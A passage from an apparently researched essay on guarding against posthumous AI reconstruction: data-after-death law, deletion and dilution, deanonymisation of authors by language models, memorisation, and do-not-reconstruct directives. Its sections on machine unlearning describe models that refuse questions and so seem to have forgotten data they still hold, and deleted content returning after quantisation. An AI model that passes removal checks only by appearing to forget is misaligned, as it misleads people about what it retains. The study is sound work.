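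The right lapses at death because the GDPR protects only the living. Member states may make their own rules for the dead, and CNIL counts eleven that have done so. Denmark extends the GDPR's protection for ten years after death. Spain lets heirs and family members have the data deleted unless the dead person forbade it. Germany and the Netherlands have added no such rules to their data protection laws.

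Since 2016, France has let people leave instructions on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their data after death. Article 85 of its data protection act allows two kinds. *Specific* instructions apply to one company, and the person records them with that company. *General* instructions apply to all of a person's data, and the law provides for a national register of them. As of October 2025, the government hadn't issued the decree needed to set up the register, so people had to leave general instructions with someone like a notary.

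If a French person leaves no instructions, the heirs can close the accounts and object to further use of the data. But the heirs can also receive files that resemble family memories, and they are the people most likely to want a deadbot. Anyone who wants their data erased should therefore ask for it explicitly.

American law offers the dead less protection. Haneman's *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) proposes a right to delete a dead person's data, which would restrict the source material rather than the reconstruction made from it. According to Peacock, a fiduciary such as an executor would have twelve months to use the right. The time limit is meant to balance the dead person's interests against society's.

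Haneman bases the proposal on the law of human remains. That law lets relatives decide what happens to a body, within limits that protect the dead person's dignity, even though they don't own it as ordinary property. They could have similar authority over the person's data. Ashley drew on the same law in 2020 to argue for posthumous privacy, citing statutes that make it a crime to desecrate a corpse.

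If the law restricts the source material, courts wouldn't have to decide which portrayals of the dead are acceptable, a question that quickly raises free speech issues. A brief right to delete can also have a permanent effect. Denmark's ten years of protection will run out long before anyone is likely to revive the dead, but a file that somebody destroys during those years will still be gone.

The proposal also has weaknesses. The fiduciary may be a grieving son who wants to build the deadbot, and twelve months is a short time for a family in mourning to find every account. The right would also apply only in the jurisdiction that adopts it. The blog flyingpenguin asks which authority could enforce a deletion request against an AI model trained in twelve countries and stored on satellites.

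The law of human remains may not be an ideal model in practice either. In *Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons*, Leshem (2024) argues that the law protects the dignity of dead bodies in many ways, but that the unclaimed bodies of poor people, Black Americans and Native Americans are regularly mistreated. A right that depends on an active fiduciary could protect people just as unevenly. Peacock notes that women, Black Americans and people on low incomes are less likely to leave estate documents.

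Van Kempen and colleagues propose three principles for companies that run generative AI:

1. **Right to be forgotten.** After a death or a long period of inactivity, the company deletes the person's data in a way that others can verify, and removes the data's influence from its models.
2. **Inheritance and ownership.** People can pass their data on to heirs, who may receive the data itself, receive its value in money, or have it deleted.
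3. **Purpose limits and harm prevention.** If a person has donated data for research or another public purpose, the company uses it only for that purpose, for an agreed period, and with safeguards for the dead person's reputation and family.

Of the right to be forgotten, data inheritance and purpose limits, only the first makes a person harder to reconstruct, and removing data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. Inheritance could make reconstruction easier, since more people would hold the data. Purpose limits, like do-not-reconstruct directives, only restrain companies that keep their agreements.

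### Never creating the record

Minimisation means not making a record. It needs no cooperation from a company or an executor, and it works as well after death as before. People can talk in person instead of writing, turn off a chatbot's memory, and decline to record a life-story interview. Disappearing messages have a similar effect, although the recipient can still photograph the screen.

The records most worth avoiding are probably those in which people describe themselves at length. Long interviews have helped language models imitate people, while Facebook posts have helped little. This evidence covers only imitation by current models, but it suggests that someone worried about reconstruction has more reason to avoid sideloads and long autobiographical interviews than holiday posts.

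Minimisation does not remove traces that already exist, so it helps the young more than the old. It also takes constant effort, and it is hard to know when to stop. A person who never wrote anything down for fear of an AI in the year 3000 would give up a lot every day to guard against something that may never happen.

### Adding false facts

Dilution means leaving the true records in place and adding false ones, so that a reconstructor can't tell which to believe. In theory, if a person adds one equally plausible false version of each of 100 facts, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations (about 10<sup>30</sup>), and only one is entirely right.

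This calculation assumes that the reconstructor has to guess. Suppose that one record gives a woman's home town as Leeds and another gives it as Lyon, and that both seem equally likely. The reconstructor then finds an independent source, such as a school register, that names the right one of the two 90 per cent of the time. If the register names Leeds, the odds in favour of Leeds are 9 to 1. A second independent source that agrees makes them 81 to 1, and a third 729 to 1. False facts about matters that other people recorded are therefore easy to filter out. (Ten websites that copied one false biography count as one source, so a lie can survive if everybody repeats it.)

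False facts about private matters are safer, because fewer sources can contradict them. A woman who falsely claims to love Vermeer may fool everyone, but she has to keep her inventions consistent with one another and with years of earlier records. If she began diluting her traces in 2026, a reconstructor could give less weight to whatever she wrote from then on.

Lies also carry information about the liar, because she would write them in her own style and with her own idea of what sounds plausible. Gwern reports in *You Should Write More Online* that language models can already identify comments Gwern posted anonymously. Turchin describes a superintelligence that tests candidate minds against the records, and such an AI could look for a mind that would tell these particular lies. This search is hypothetical, but it wouldn't require the AI to believe any of her statements.

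Diluting a person's traces with false information works best against a reconstructor who doesn't check anything. But such a person might build the model anyway, with errors such as the wrong home town. If the model were conscious, having false memories would not make it suffer less. Deletion can leave a reconstructor with too little material to build a model, whereas dilution still leaves plenty.

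Dilution also deceives the living. A false allergy in a medical file could kill the person it was meant to protect, and a false affair in a diary could hurt a widow who finds it. Grandchildren would inherit an invented family history, and a deadbot would repeat it to them. Deletion is usually more honest, because a person who burns a diary isn't telling anyone a lie. Elder (2023) observes in *Data After Death* that nobody can tell others everything, and that withholding information is deceptive only if the information would matter to the audience.

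Openly fictional writing deceives nobody, but for the same reason it is unlikely to fool a reconstructor. Dilution may be worth using for trivial things, such as giving a shop a false birthday, but it seems much worse than deletion as a defence against revival.

### What families and historians lose

Elder retells the story of a man who switched on an old games console years after his father died. They used to play a racing game together that saved the fastest lap and replayed it as a "ghost" car, and the game still replayed his father's lap. The son practised until he could beat it, then stopped just short of the finish line, because winning would have overwritten the lap.

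That file was precious to the son but could hardly help anyone rebuild his father's mind. Families can often keep what they value most without leaving much for a reconstructor. A few dozen birthday photographs mean a lot to children and reveal little about how their mother thought, while her private messages may matter less to them and reveal far more. Voice recordings are a harder case, since a family may treasure them and a swindler can use them to clone the person's voice.

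Deletion would also deprive historians of evidence. Bunk's *dead links* points out that the web is already difficult to preserve. Selective deletion would also distort what remains. Dissidents have more reason than most to fear a hostile reconstructor, so they might delete the most, leaving later historians more reliant on their persecutors' records.

Some people infer a duty to preserve digital remains. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi take a more moderate position. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their work, they would treat digital remains as "informational corpses" that have inherent value and that companies may not use solely for profit.

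Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2022), in *Ethical Reflections on Handling Digital Remains*, argue for the opposite duty from the point of view of computing professionals, who have to store and manage dead users' content. Citing privacy, practicality and the environmental impact of storage, they conclude that digital remains ought to be deleted unless another consideration overrides this. As Elder describes the argument, a database administrator has a duty to delete data just as others may have a duty to bury or cremate a body. Otherwise anyone could stockpile the data and use it for new purposes.

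The comparison with burial is imperfect. A corpse decays, so somebody has to deal with it soon, whereas *The politics of postmortem privacy* (2026) describes digital data as resistant to decay and easy to replicate. A funeral also leaves the family's photographs intact, while deleting an account may destroy the only copies. An administrator can't know whether other copies exist without asking the family. A sensible version of the duty would give relatives time to copy what they want before the company deletes the data.

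How companies handled the accounts of people who left no instructions would also matter. Deletion by default would protect those who fear reconstruction but never acted to prevent it. It would also end the hopes of people like Turchin of being reconstructed, unless they remembered to opt out. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan in which many preferred deletion, and only about a fifth would let companies use their data commercially, even for payment during their lifetime. This somewhat supports deletion as the default, though the survey asked about commercial avatars and not about being brought back to life.

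Elder prefers to let the data of the dead mingle with the lives of others, as the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi recommends for the body. Elder welcomes the way the son with the racing game remembered his father, but thinks it would be wrong to "resurrect" the father with AI, because he can no longer take part in telling his own story. This is an attractive view of how decent people should treat the data, but it leaves the data where someone with worse intentions could find it.

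### Writing for future AI

Deletion also gives up the kind of influence on AI that Gwern hopes to gain by writing. Gwern thinks people who stay offline are erasing their facts, values and goals from future language models. Gwern would pay to have all of Gwern.net included in training data, and uploads heavily annotated code so that models become more useful for the same kind of work. The earliest training data might matter most, because later AIs may learn from text that earlier ones produced.

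Gwern acknowledges the risks of exposure but thinks people give them too much weight because the threats are immediate and the benefits come later. This is a fair description of embarrassment or harassment, but hostile revival would come later than nearly all of the benefits.

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander is less sure that there are any benefits. Alexander's example is a good essay in favour of atheism. One more essay will barely affect an AI that averages over everything it has read, and an AI that reasons through the question itself will soon be far beyond what the essay could teach it. AI companies will train their models to be neutral on religion anyway. The essay could matter only to an AI between these extremes, and Alexander doubts that anyone has a theory of AI motivation that predicts one.

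Alexander's objection to being modelled is mostly emotional. The blogger hates reading AI imitations of Alexander's style, which reproduce its worst habits, and doesn't want to be "an ape in some transhuman zoo" that shows visitors what bloggers used to be like. This is a reason to avoid reconstruction regardless of how likely torture is, though such a fate is milder than torture and the objection isn't an argument that being resurrectable is dangerous.

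Alexander also suggests a way to have some influence without leaving enough material for a reconstruction. If a future AI polled the living and the dead about their values, a short list of moral opinions might serve a person as well as a career of writing. Someone who fears revival could publish such a list, or impersonal arguments and useful code, and keep the diaries offline. This wouldn't satisfy Gwern, who wants models to take on a writer's identity as well as their opinions. Even impersonal essays reveal a style, but a few of them contain far less than the 10 megabytes Turchin thinks a mind requires.

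## Why traces survive deletion

Deleting a record usually destroys only one copy. A reconstructor may find another copy or infer the record's contents from what other people wrote. The evidence comes from present-day systems that copy data, identify people and imitate them. Nobody knows whether surviving traces could ever support a conscious revival.

### The copies of one post

Suppose a woman writes a post about her father's death on a public forum and deletes it a week later. The post disappears from the page at once, but it stays in the forum's backups until the company overwrites them, which may take weeks or months.

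By the time a woman's forum post is deleted, outsiders may have copied it. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine save pages so that people can still read them after the originals vanish. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, collects billions of pages that anyone can download, and AI developers use them as training data. A data broker may have scraped the forum to add to its file on her. Criminals who break into the forum's servers can copy the whole database and sell it. Her cousin may have taken a screenshot the evening the post appeared.

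She can ask the archive to remove the page, and in some places she can make the broker delete its file. But she can't ask the thieves to delete their copy, she has no list of who downloaded the crawl, and she doesn't know about the screenshot.

Courts can also make a company keep what its users have deleted. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, as part of a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news organisations. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence that users had infringed copyright.

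OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the court order to save ChatGPT logs overrode this even for temporary private chats. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists a few exceptions, including ChatGPT Enterprise and business customers whose contracts ruled out any retention.

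The order lasted about four and a half months, until an agreement between the parties let OpenAI resume deleting chats on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that the logs already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In late October, OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It said that only a small legal and security team could open them. An American who deleted a chat in June would have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI may still have had it in October.

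Even without a court order, companies differ in how long they keep deleted chats. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) found that Anthropic kept them for 30 days unless the law required longer, while the companion service Character.AI gave no clear limit for data it kept for legal or safety reasons.

### If there are twenty copies

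If each of *n* attempts to erase a copy succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each of 20 copies has an independent 90 per cent chance of being deleted, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, each deletion would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

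Real deletion failures are often correlated, because one company may hold several copies or one event may block several deletions. In the table, each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, and only the correlation between failures varies.

| How the 20 attempts are related | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| All independent | 88% |
| A single event with a 5% chance saves every copy, and other failures are independent | 68% |
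| Five companies hold four copies each, and each company erases all four or none | 41% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 10% |

In every row, two copies survive on average. When copies tend to survive or disappear together, the survivors are concentrated in fewer cases. This helps someone who needs every copy gone, since one surviving copy may be as bad for her as 20.

But the events that cause correlated failures also tend to make each attempt less reliable. For example, she might die before she sends any requests. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, and her attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that a copy survives rises from 88 to 91 per cent. The formula also covers only copies that somebody tries to erase. If the cousin keeps the screenshot, a copy survives even if every other one is erased.

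A surviving copy is harmless, however, if no reconstructor ever finds it. Suppose each surviving copy has a one-in-ten chance of being found. Each of the original 20 copies then has a 1 per cent chance of both surviving and being found, and the chance that this happens to at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 per cent. Deletion can therefore be worthwhile even when it almost certainly leaves a copy behind.

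### What other people's records reveal

*Third-party traces* are information about a person in other people's records, accounts, memories or genes. The woman's sister may have ten years of her messages, and a colleague's diary may describe her temper, but the woman can't delete either one.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tried to measure how much people's contacts reveal about them. They collected nearly 31 million Twitter posts and studied 927 users, along with the 15 contacts each user mentioned most often. They estimated how uncertain each user's next word was, given everything the user had already posted. The typical uncertainty was about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words.

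A result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty, *h*, into a ceiling Π on how often any method could predict the next word correctly. If the user has a vocabulary of *z* words, Π is the solution of

*h* = −Π log<sub>2</sub> Π − (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(*z* − 1).

For 6.6 bits and 5,000 words, the ceiling is about 54 per cent.

Bagrow and colleagues then repeated the estimate using only the contacts' posts. Eight or nine contacts were enough to match what the user's own past posts revealed. When the researchers extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts, the ceiling on accuracy was 61 per cent from the contacts alone and 64 per cent with the user's own posts added. A platform could therefore keep about 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy after a user deletes their account.

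The 95 per cent figure overstates how futile deletion is. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the ceiling on predicting the user's next word was still 51 per cent, because people share a language and discuss the same news. Real contacts add about 10 points to that baseline, and the user's own posts add another 3. Contacts thus supply about three quarters of the information specific to the user. Their posts also revealed less about the longer term than the user's own posts did, so they may be a better guide to what she is discussing this week than to who she is. No actual program reached these ceilings, which don't measure how well a person's character can be predicted.

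A *shadow profile* is a file on somebody who never joined a platform, built from what its members upload, such as address books and photographs. Bagrow and colleagues think their results show that such profiling is possible in principle, but their evidence about non-members is indirect. Everyone they studied had an account, and they identified each user's contacts from that user's own posts. A platform would have to identify a non-member's contacts some other way.

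Relatives' DNA can identify a person too. In 2018, police in California traced the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose genetic profiles were on a genealogy website. Close relatives also carry much of the person's DNA sequence. Each child inherits a random half of their mother's genome, so *n* children together carry on average 1 − (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> of it, which is 87.5 per cent for three children. If a mother of three has her own DNA sample destroyed, her children will still carry most of her genome.

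### Guessing attributes and naming authors

People who post under a pseudonym may assume that nobody will connect those posts with them. Language models have made this much less safe.

Multimodal language models can infer facts that a person never states. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could infer 12 attributes, including income, health and religion, from social media posts and pictures. The models were faster and more accurate than human judges. Pictures helped a lot with some attributes; one model's score for describing a person's appearance rose from about 1 out of 100 to 34. But the people were fictional, and an AI had written their profiles so that income fitted occupation and hobbies fitted age. Models that rely on stereotypes may therefore have done better than they would with real people.

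Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web access could name people from descriptions with direct identifiers removed. The descriptions were of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their names are probably easier to find than people who hide them. The agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

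Linking two anonymous accounts was harder in some settings. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across film communities, they found only 2.8 per cent of the true matches at 99 per cent precision. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, picked out texts by the same author from pools of tens of thousands far more often than by chance.

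The newest models can name some authors without searching the web. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (April 2026) reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished snippets of her writing, each about 150 words long, and it named her every time. It couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on a much larger scale. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, without a list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 confidential reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other work.

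The model also identified the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69 per cent for users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, and 2 per cent for those with none. When the model's own confidence estimate was 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time, so a stalker could ignore the less confident guesses and rely on the rest.

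Obscure people are less likely to be identified from their writing, but this protection covers fewer and fewer people. With little reasoning, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote about 8 per cent of comments from accounts it rated as slightly familiar. With maximum reasoning, the figure was roughly 40 per cent. Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it. Of 34 stories by writers whom Claude Opus 5.5 knew very well, it named the writer of 32 before rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards.

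Anyone who wants to limit their traces should therefore count their pseudonymous posts among them.

### What a trained model keeps

If the woman's post was in training data, it may have influenced a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model sometimes *memorises* a passage and can reproduce it word for word. More often, the passage has a *diffuse influence*: it slightly changes how the model writes or what it predicts, and nobody can locate that change in the weights.

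Memorisation can expose personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models could complete 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data when given the words that came before each one. Larger models memorised more. A model with 160 million weights completed 2.7 per cent exactly, and one with 6.9 billion completed 13.6 per cent.

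But a model has limited room for memorised text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens developers train such models on. Turchin's 10 megabytes of essential memories for one person would take up less than 0.3 per cent of that space, but ordinary training does little to make a model memorise them.

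It is also easy to misjudge what a model has memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that producing a training passage isn't proof of memorisation, since a model can also reproduce text it never saw in training, for instance when asked to repeat a passage. For someone who wants to be forgotten, it is more dangerous to assume that a model retains nothing from a passage because it doesn't reproduce it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which information from training data remained recoverable even after developers blocked exact reproduction.

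Diffuse influence may matter more to a reconstructor, because it can include a person's style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit community, had it write two comments as that user, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the imitated user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that were very familiar to it and that it could identify from real comments. It never did so for the 149 accounts that were unfamiliar to it and that it could not identify. This is weak evidence that the imitations were good, because the same model wrote and judged them, and a friend of the user might not be fooled. Still, somebody who wanted a crude deadbot of a prolific commenter might need only the username, even if the commenter had deleted every post.

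### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to restrict the term to methods that aim to produce a model like one trained without that data. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is *exact* if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the remaining data. It is *approximate* if the probabilities differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

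One common tolerance uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set of possible outcomes *S*,

P(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(retrained model in *S*) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Retraining from scratch is the obvious exact method, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Developers can reduce the computation by dividing the data among separate parts of a model and retraining only the affected part. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) demonstrates another approach, in which developers log every step of a training run, return to a version saved before the unwanted data first appeared, and replay the run without it. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay was bit-for-bit identical to a separate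 run without the data.

This works only if the developer kept the log and a suitable saved version, so it can't be applied to an ordinary model afterwards. It may also save very little work. If a person's *k* posts are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first one appears on average after 1/(*k* + 1) of the run. With 3,000 posts, the developer would have to repeat about 99.97 per cent of the training. Prolific writers, about whom models learn the most, therefore require the most retraining to remove.

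Most developers who try to remove information from a language model therefore adjust the finished model. They may train it to give the unwanted answers a low probability, scramble its internal response to certain topics, or train it to reply "I don't know". They may instead leave the weights unchanged and filter the output. Yoon and colleagues call these methods suppression, obfuscation or refusal, because none of them guarantees a model like one that was never trained on the data.

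### How researchers test removal

The well-known TOFU benchmark uses invented authors, so researchers can train one model with facts about an author and another without them. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and check whether its answers resemble the second's. Yoon and colleagues criticize some later studies for dropping this comparison and counting any failure to give the right answer as success. By that standard, unlearning succeeds if a model refuses every question about a woman, even if her posts still shape its weights. Such a model also behaves differently from one that never saw her posts, which would sometimes guess her home town correctly.

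Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested 11 methods for removing data from a model. They checked whether each method removed the requested data, preserved the model's other abilities, hid from outsiders that anything was missing, and let the provider show that the deletion had happened. No method passed all four tests, but four methods failed only one.

For the last test, the provider compares the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to each answer. If deletion worked, these should differ a lot for the deleted material and hardly at all for the rest. But a large difference can also expose the person who asked for the deletion. If a model answers strangely whenever somebody mentions a certain woman, an outsider can infer that it once had data about her and that she wanted it deleted.

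In Tiwary and colleagues' remedy, the original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that reveal deleted material. This hides the difference well, but the provider must keep running the model that still contains the data, so the remedy offers little protection if someone steals that model.

### Suppressed material that comes back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that many models that seem to have forgotten something can relearn it after brief further training. In one case, accuracy on the deleted material fell from 78.9 to 71 per cent, then recovered to about 77. In other cases, the model seemed to lose most of its abilities, including unrelated ones, and regained them just as easily. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the information had remained in the weights.

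Training the model on the deleted data restored the forgotten information fastest, though someone who already has that data gains little by recovering it from a model. But training on related or even unrelated text also worked, more slowly. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent, so lasting removal may be possible, but it is rare.

Sometimes deleted content returns by accident. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often *quantise* it, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that rounding to 4 bits brought back deleted content in models that had passed their checks at full precision. Rounding to 8 bits did not bring it back.

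*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) suggests that traces survive because rounding a model's weights erases most of the changes made by unlearning. In a model with 8 billion weights, unlearning typically changes each weight by about a millionth, while the steps between rounded values are about 840 times as wide, so most weights round to the same value as before. The paper proposes making larger changes to fewer weights. By its formula, an equally large overall update would have to be concentrated in about 11,000 of the 8 billion weights for the typical change to be as wide as one step.

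The amount recovered after deletion varies widely. The paper's own tests recovered little, while an earlier study it cites reported recovery of up to 83 per cent. All these experiments concern facts, passages and skills. Nobody has tested whether the same methods can remove a person's style or outlook, which is harder to define and probably harder to erase.

### Downloaded models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People who download them can run the model offline on their own computers, copy the weights, or train new models from them. The developer can release a corrected version, but can't reach the old copies or find out how many there are. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and could punish users who keep them if it can identify those users, but it can't disable the copies.

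Anyone who has the weights can also remove the defences a provider relies on. Output filters don't come with the file, and whoever holds it can retrain or round the weights as often as they like. A developer's promise to unlearn someone's data therefore protects that person only from people who use the developer's service.

Open models currently seem to hold less information about individuals than the best closed ones. In Desai and colleagues' test on confidential reviews, the downloadable DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named 5.4 per cent of the reviewers, a tenth of Fable 5.2's share. That result is for only one open model, and today's closed models could leak. If developers later publish models as capable as today's closed ones, those models may hold information about as many people, and anyone who wants to be forgotten will need to have deleted their posts before the training data was collected.

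### Encrypted messages recorded today

Deleting a message from both phones doesn't delete a copy that someone intercepted in transit. The copy is normally encrypted, but a spy agency can store it and wait for a way to read it. Few others record traffic on a large scale, so the risk comes mainly from states.

Devices that have never communicated before use *public-key* encryption to agree on a secret key over an open network. They then encrypt the message with that key using a faster *symmetric* method, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the text. An eavesdropper who recorded both steps can attack the public-key step, recover the secret key, and read everything encrypted with it.

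Public-key methods depend on mathematical problems that people expect to be hard. RSA, an old and widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a huge number. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents beat the public record for factoring such a number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. RSA keys now usually have at least 2,048 bits and are vastly harder to factor, so messages protected by them remain unreadable for now. A large quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key methods that most recorded traffic relies on. Some browsers and messaging apps have already switched to methods designed to resist quantum computers, but switching doesn't protect anything an eavesdropper recorded earlier.

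Symmetric encryption of stored data resists quantum attack much better. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or over ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A diary on an encrypted disk whose key is gone should therefore stay unreadable, but a copy sent to a friend in 2015 may not.

### What deletion still achieves

How much deletion protects a person depends mainly on who else has had access to the material.

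| Material | Who else may hold it | What deletion achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A diary that nobody else has seen | Probably nobody | Removes nearly everything |
| Chatbot conversations | The company, and a court's archive in rare cases | Usually works after a delay, unless a model has already trained on them |
| Messages to a friend | The friend, the service, perhaps an eavesdropper | Little, unless the friend deletes them too |
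| Pseudonymous posts | Archives, training collections, existing models | Keeps them out of future collections |
| Decades of writing under one's own name | All of these, and many readers | Makes the record harder to find, but seldom removes it |

Deletion works best on private material that nobody has shared, because there is only one copy to destroy and no model has trained on it. Friends may know some of what a diary says, but they can't supply the thoughts its owner never told them.

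A lifelong public record is the worst case for deletion. Someone who has blogged for 20 years can take the site down, which will keep the posts out of future crawls of the site and stop a company that uses only what it can easily find. But archives and earlier training collections will still have most of the posts, and a determined reconstructor could probably find a copy.

A blogger may still gain by destroying private papers, the one part of the archive that strangers haven't already copied. If the public writing alone isn't enough to reconstruct the blogger's mind, the diaries and letters could supply what is missing.

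## Writing a do-not-reconstruct directive

Deletion leaves copies in archives, in trained models and on other people's phones. A do-not-reconstruct directive is a request not to recreate the person from those copies. It won't stop a hostile reconstructor, but many relatives and companies might comply.

### The "do not bot me" clause

In *Governing ghostbots* (2023), legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey proposed a standard directive called a "do not bot me" clause. People would put it in a will or record it with an online platform's own tool. It would be binding unless there was good evidence that the public interest required otherwise.

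A company that sells chatbots has no reason to read its subjects' wills, so Harbinja and colleagues also suggest a searchable register of refusals. Companies would have to check it before building a bot, and could face civil or criminal penalties for ignoring a refusal. In the Law Society of Scotland's *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023), McVey suggests a global database and says people could put the clause in contracts as well as wills.

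A platform could also delete a person's data automatically once it had proof of death, but platforms have no electronic system for recognising foreign death certificates. A register of refusals could avoid this problem if companies had to check it before modelling anyone, dead or alive. The register would still need a way to distinguish people with the same name. It should also return only a yes or no for a particular person, since a public list of people who dread reconstruction might be useful to their enemies.

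Some people want such a veto. In 2023, US writer Colette Shade responded to a deadbot service by announcing on Twitter that she was making a will to rule out a deadbot of herself. But Harbinja and colleagues also cite research on a "post-mortem privacy paradox", in which people say they want to protect or delete their data after death but don't use the tools for doing so. Many people who object to deadbots would probably never register, so a company shouldn't treat a missing entry as consent.

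### Where the medical analogy holds

A do-not-resuscitate order tells medical staff not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. As Bach explains in *Digital Directives*, people make medical directives so that their families know what care they would want if they couldn't speak for themselves. A do-not-reconstruct directive has the same purpose. Like a do-not-resuscitate order, it records a decision someone made in advance for a time when nobody can ask them, and it only asks others not to do something.

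But a medical order binds identified carers for a short time. They have the patient in front of them and know what resuscitation involves. A do-not-reconstruct directive addresses unknown parties, has no end date, and partly concerns a technology that doesn't exist. A patient can also cancel a medical order later, but no one can cancel their own do-not-reconstruct directive after death.

Some of the differences favour the directive. Doctors have minutes to act, so they normally try to save a patient unless they know of a refusal. A reconstructor can spend a year looking for a directive without making the dead person worse off, so the default could be not to reconstruct anyone without permission. Mistakes are also easier to correct. A patient dies if doctors obey an outdated order, but somebody can still revive a person whose outdated directive was obeyed, provided the traces survive.

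### What the directive has to settle

A woman might be happy for her family to play her recordings, but not for a chatbot to invent new sentences in her voice. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) separates speech that a system replays or retrieves from speech that it infers. One of its cases is the Dadbot, which James Vlahos built from about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father. The Dadbot mainly used stories, jokes, songs and recordings from those interviews, and sometimes it had no answer. A directive could use this distinction to allow a system like the Dadbot but forbid a chatbot that invents new sentences.

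The directive needs a separate clause on revival. If that clause says only "do not bring me back", a reconstructor who believes that a copy is a different person can claim to be obeying it. The clause should cover any mind modelled on the person who wrote it, whether or not that mind would be the same person.

She could also list forbidden data, such as emails and voice messages. But her brother could write down everything he remembers about her and give that to a language model. Banning the reconstruction itself would cover every source, though it would also restrict what he may do with his own memories. It seems reasonable to ask him not to build an interactive copy of her, but unreasonable to ask him not to write a memoir.

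She also has to decide who can make exceptions. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks whether next of kin should be able to consent for the dead, and what happens if they use the duplicate to promote a political cause the dead person opposed. It is safer to name one trusted person or to allow no exceptions. Everyone she could name will be dead in 300 years, so for a revival that far off she has to rely on written conditions.

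How long the directive should last depends on what it forbids. *“Virtually” Still Immortal*, advice from the Canadian law firm Hull & Hull, suggests that an authorised bot should shut down automatically five years after the person's death unless a "Digital Legacy Guardian" renews it. A ban on deadbots could reasonably lapse once everyone who knew the person has died, but a ban on revival that lapsed then might end before revival became possible.

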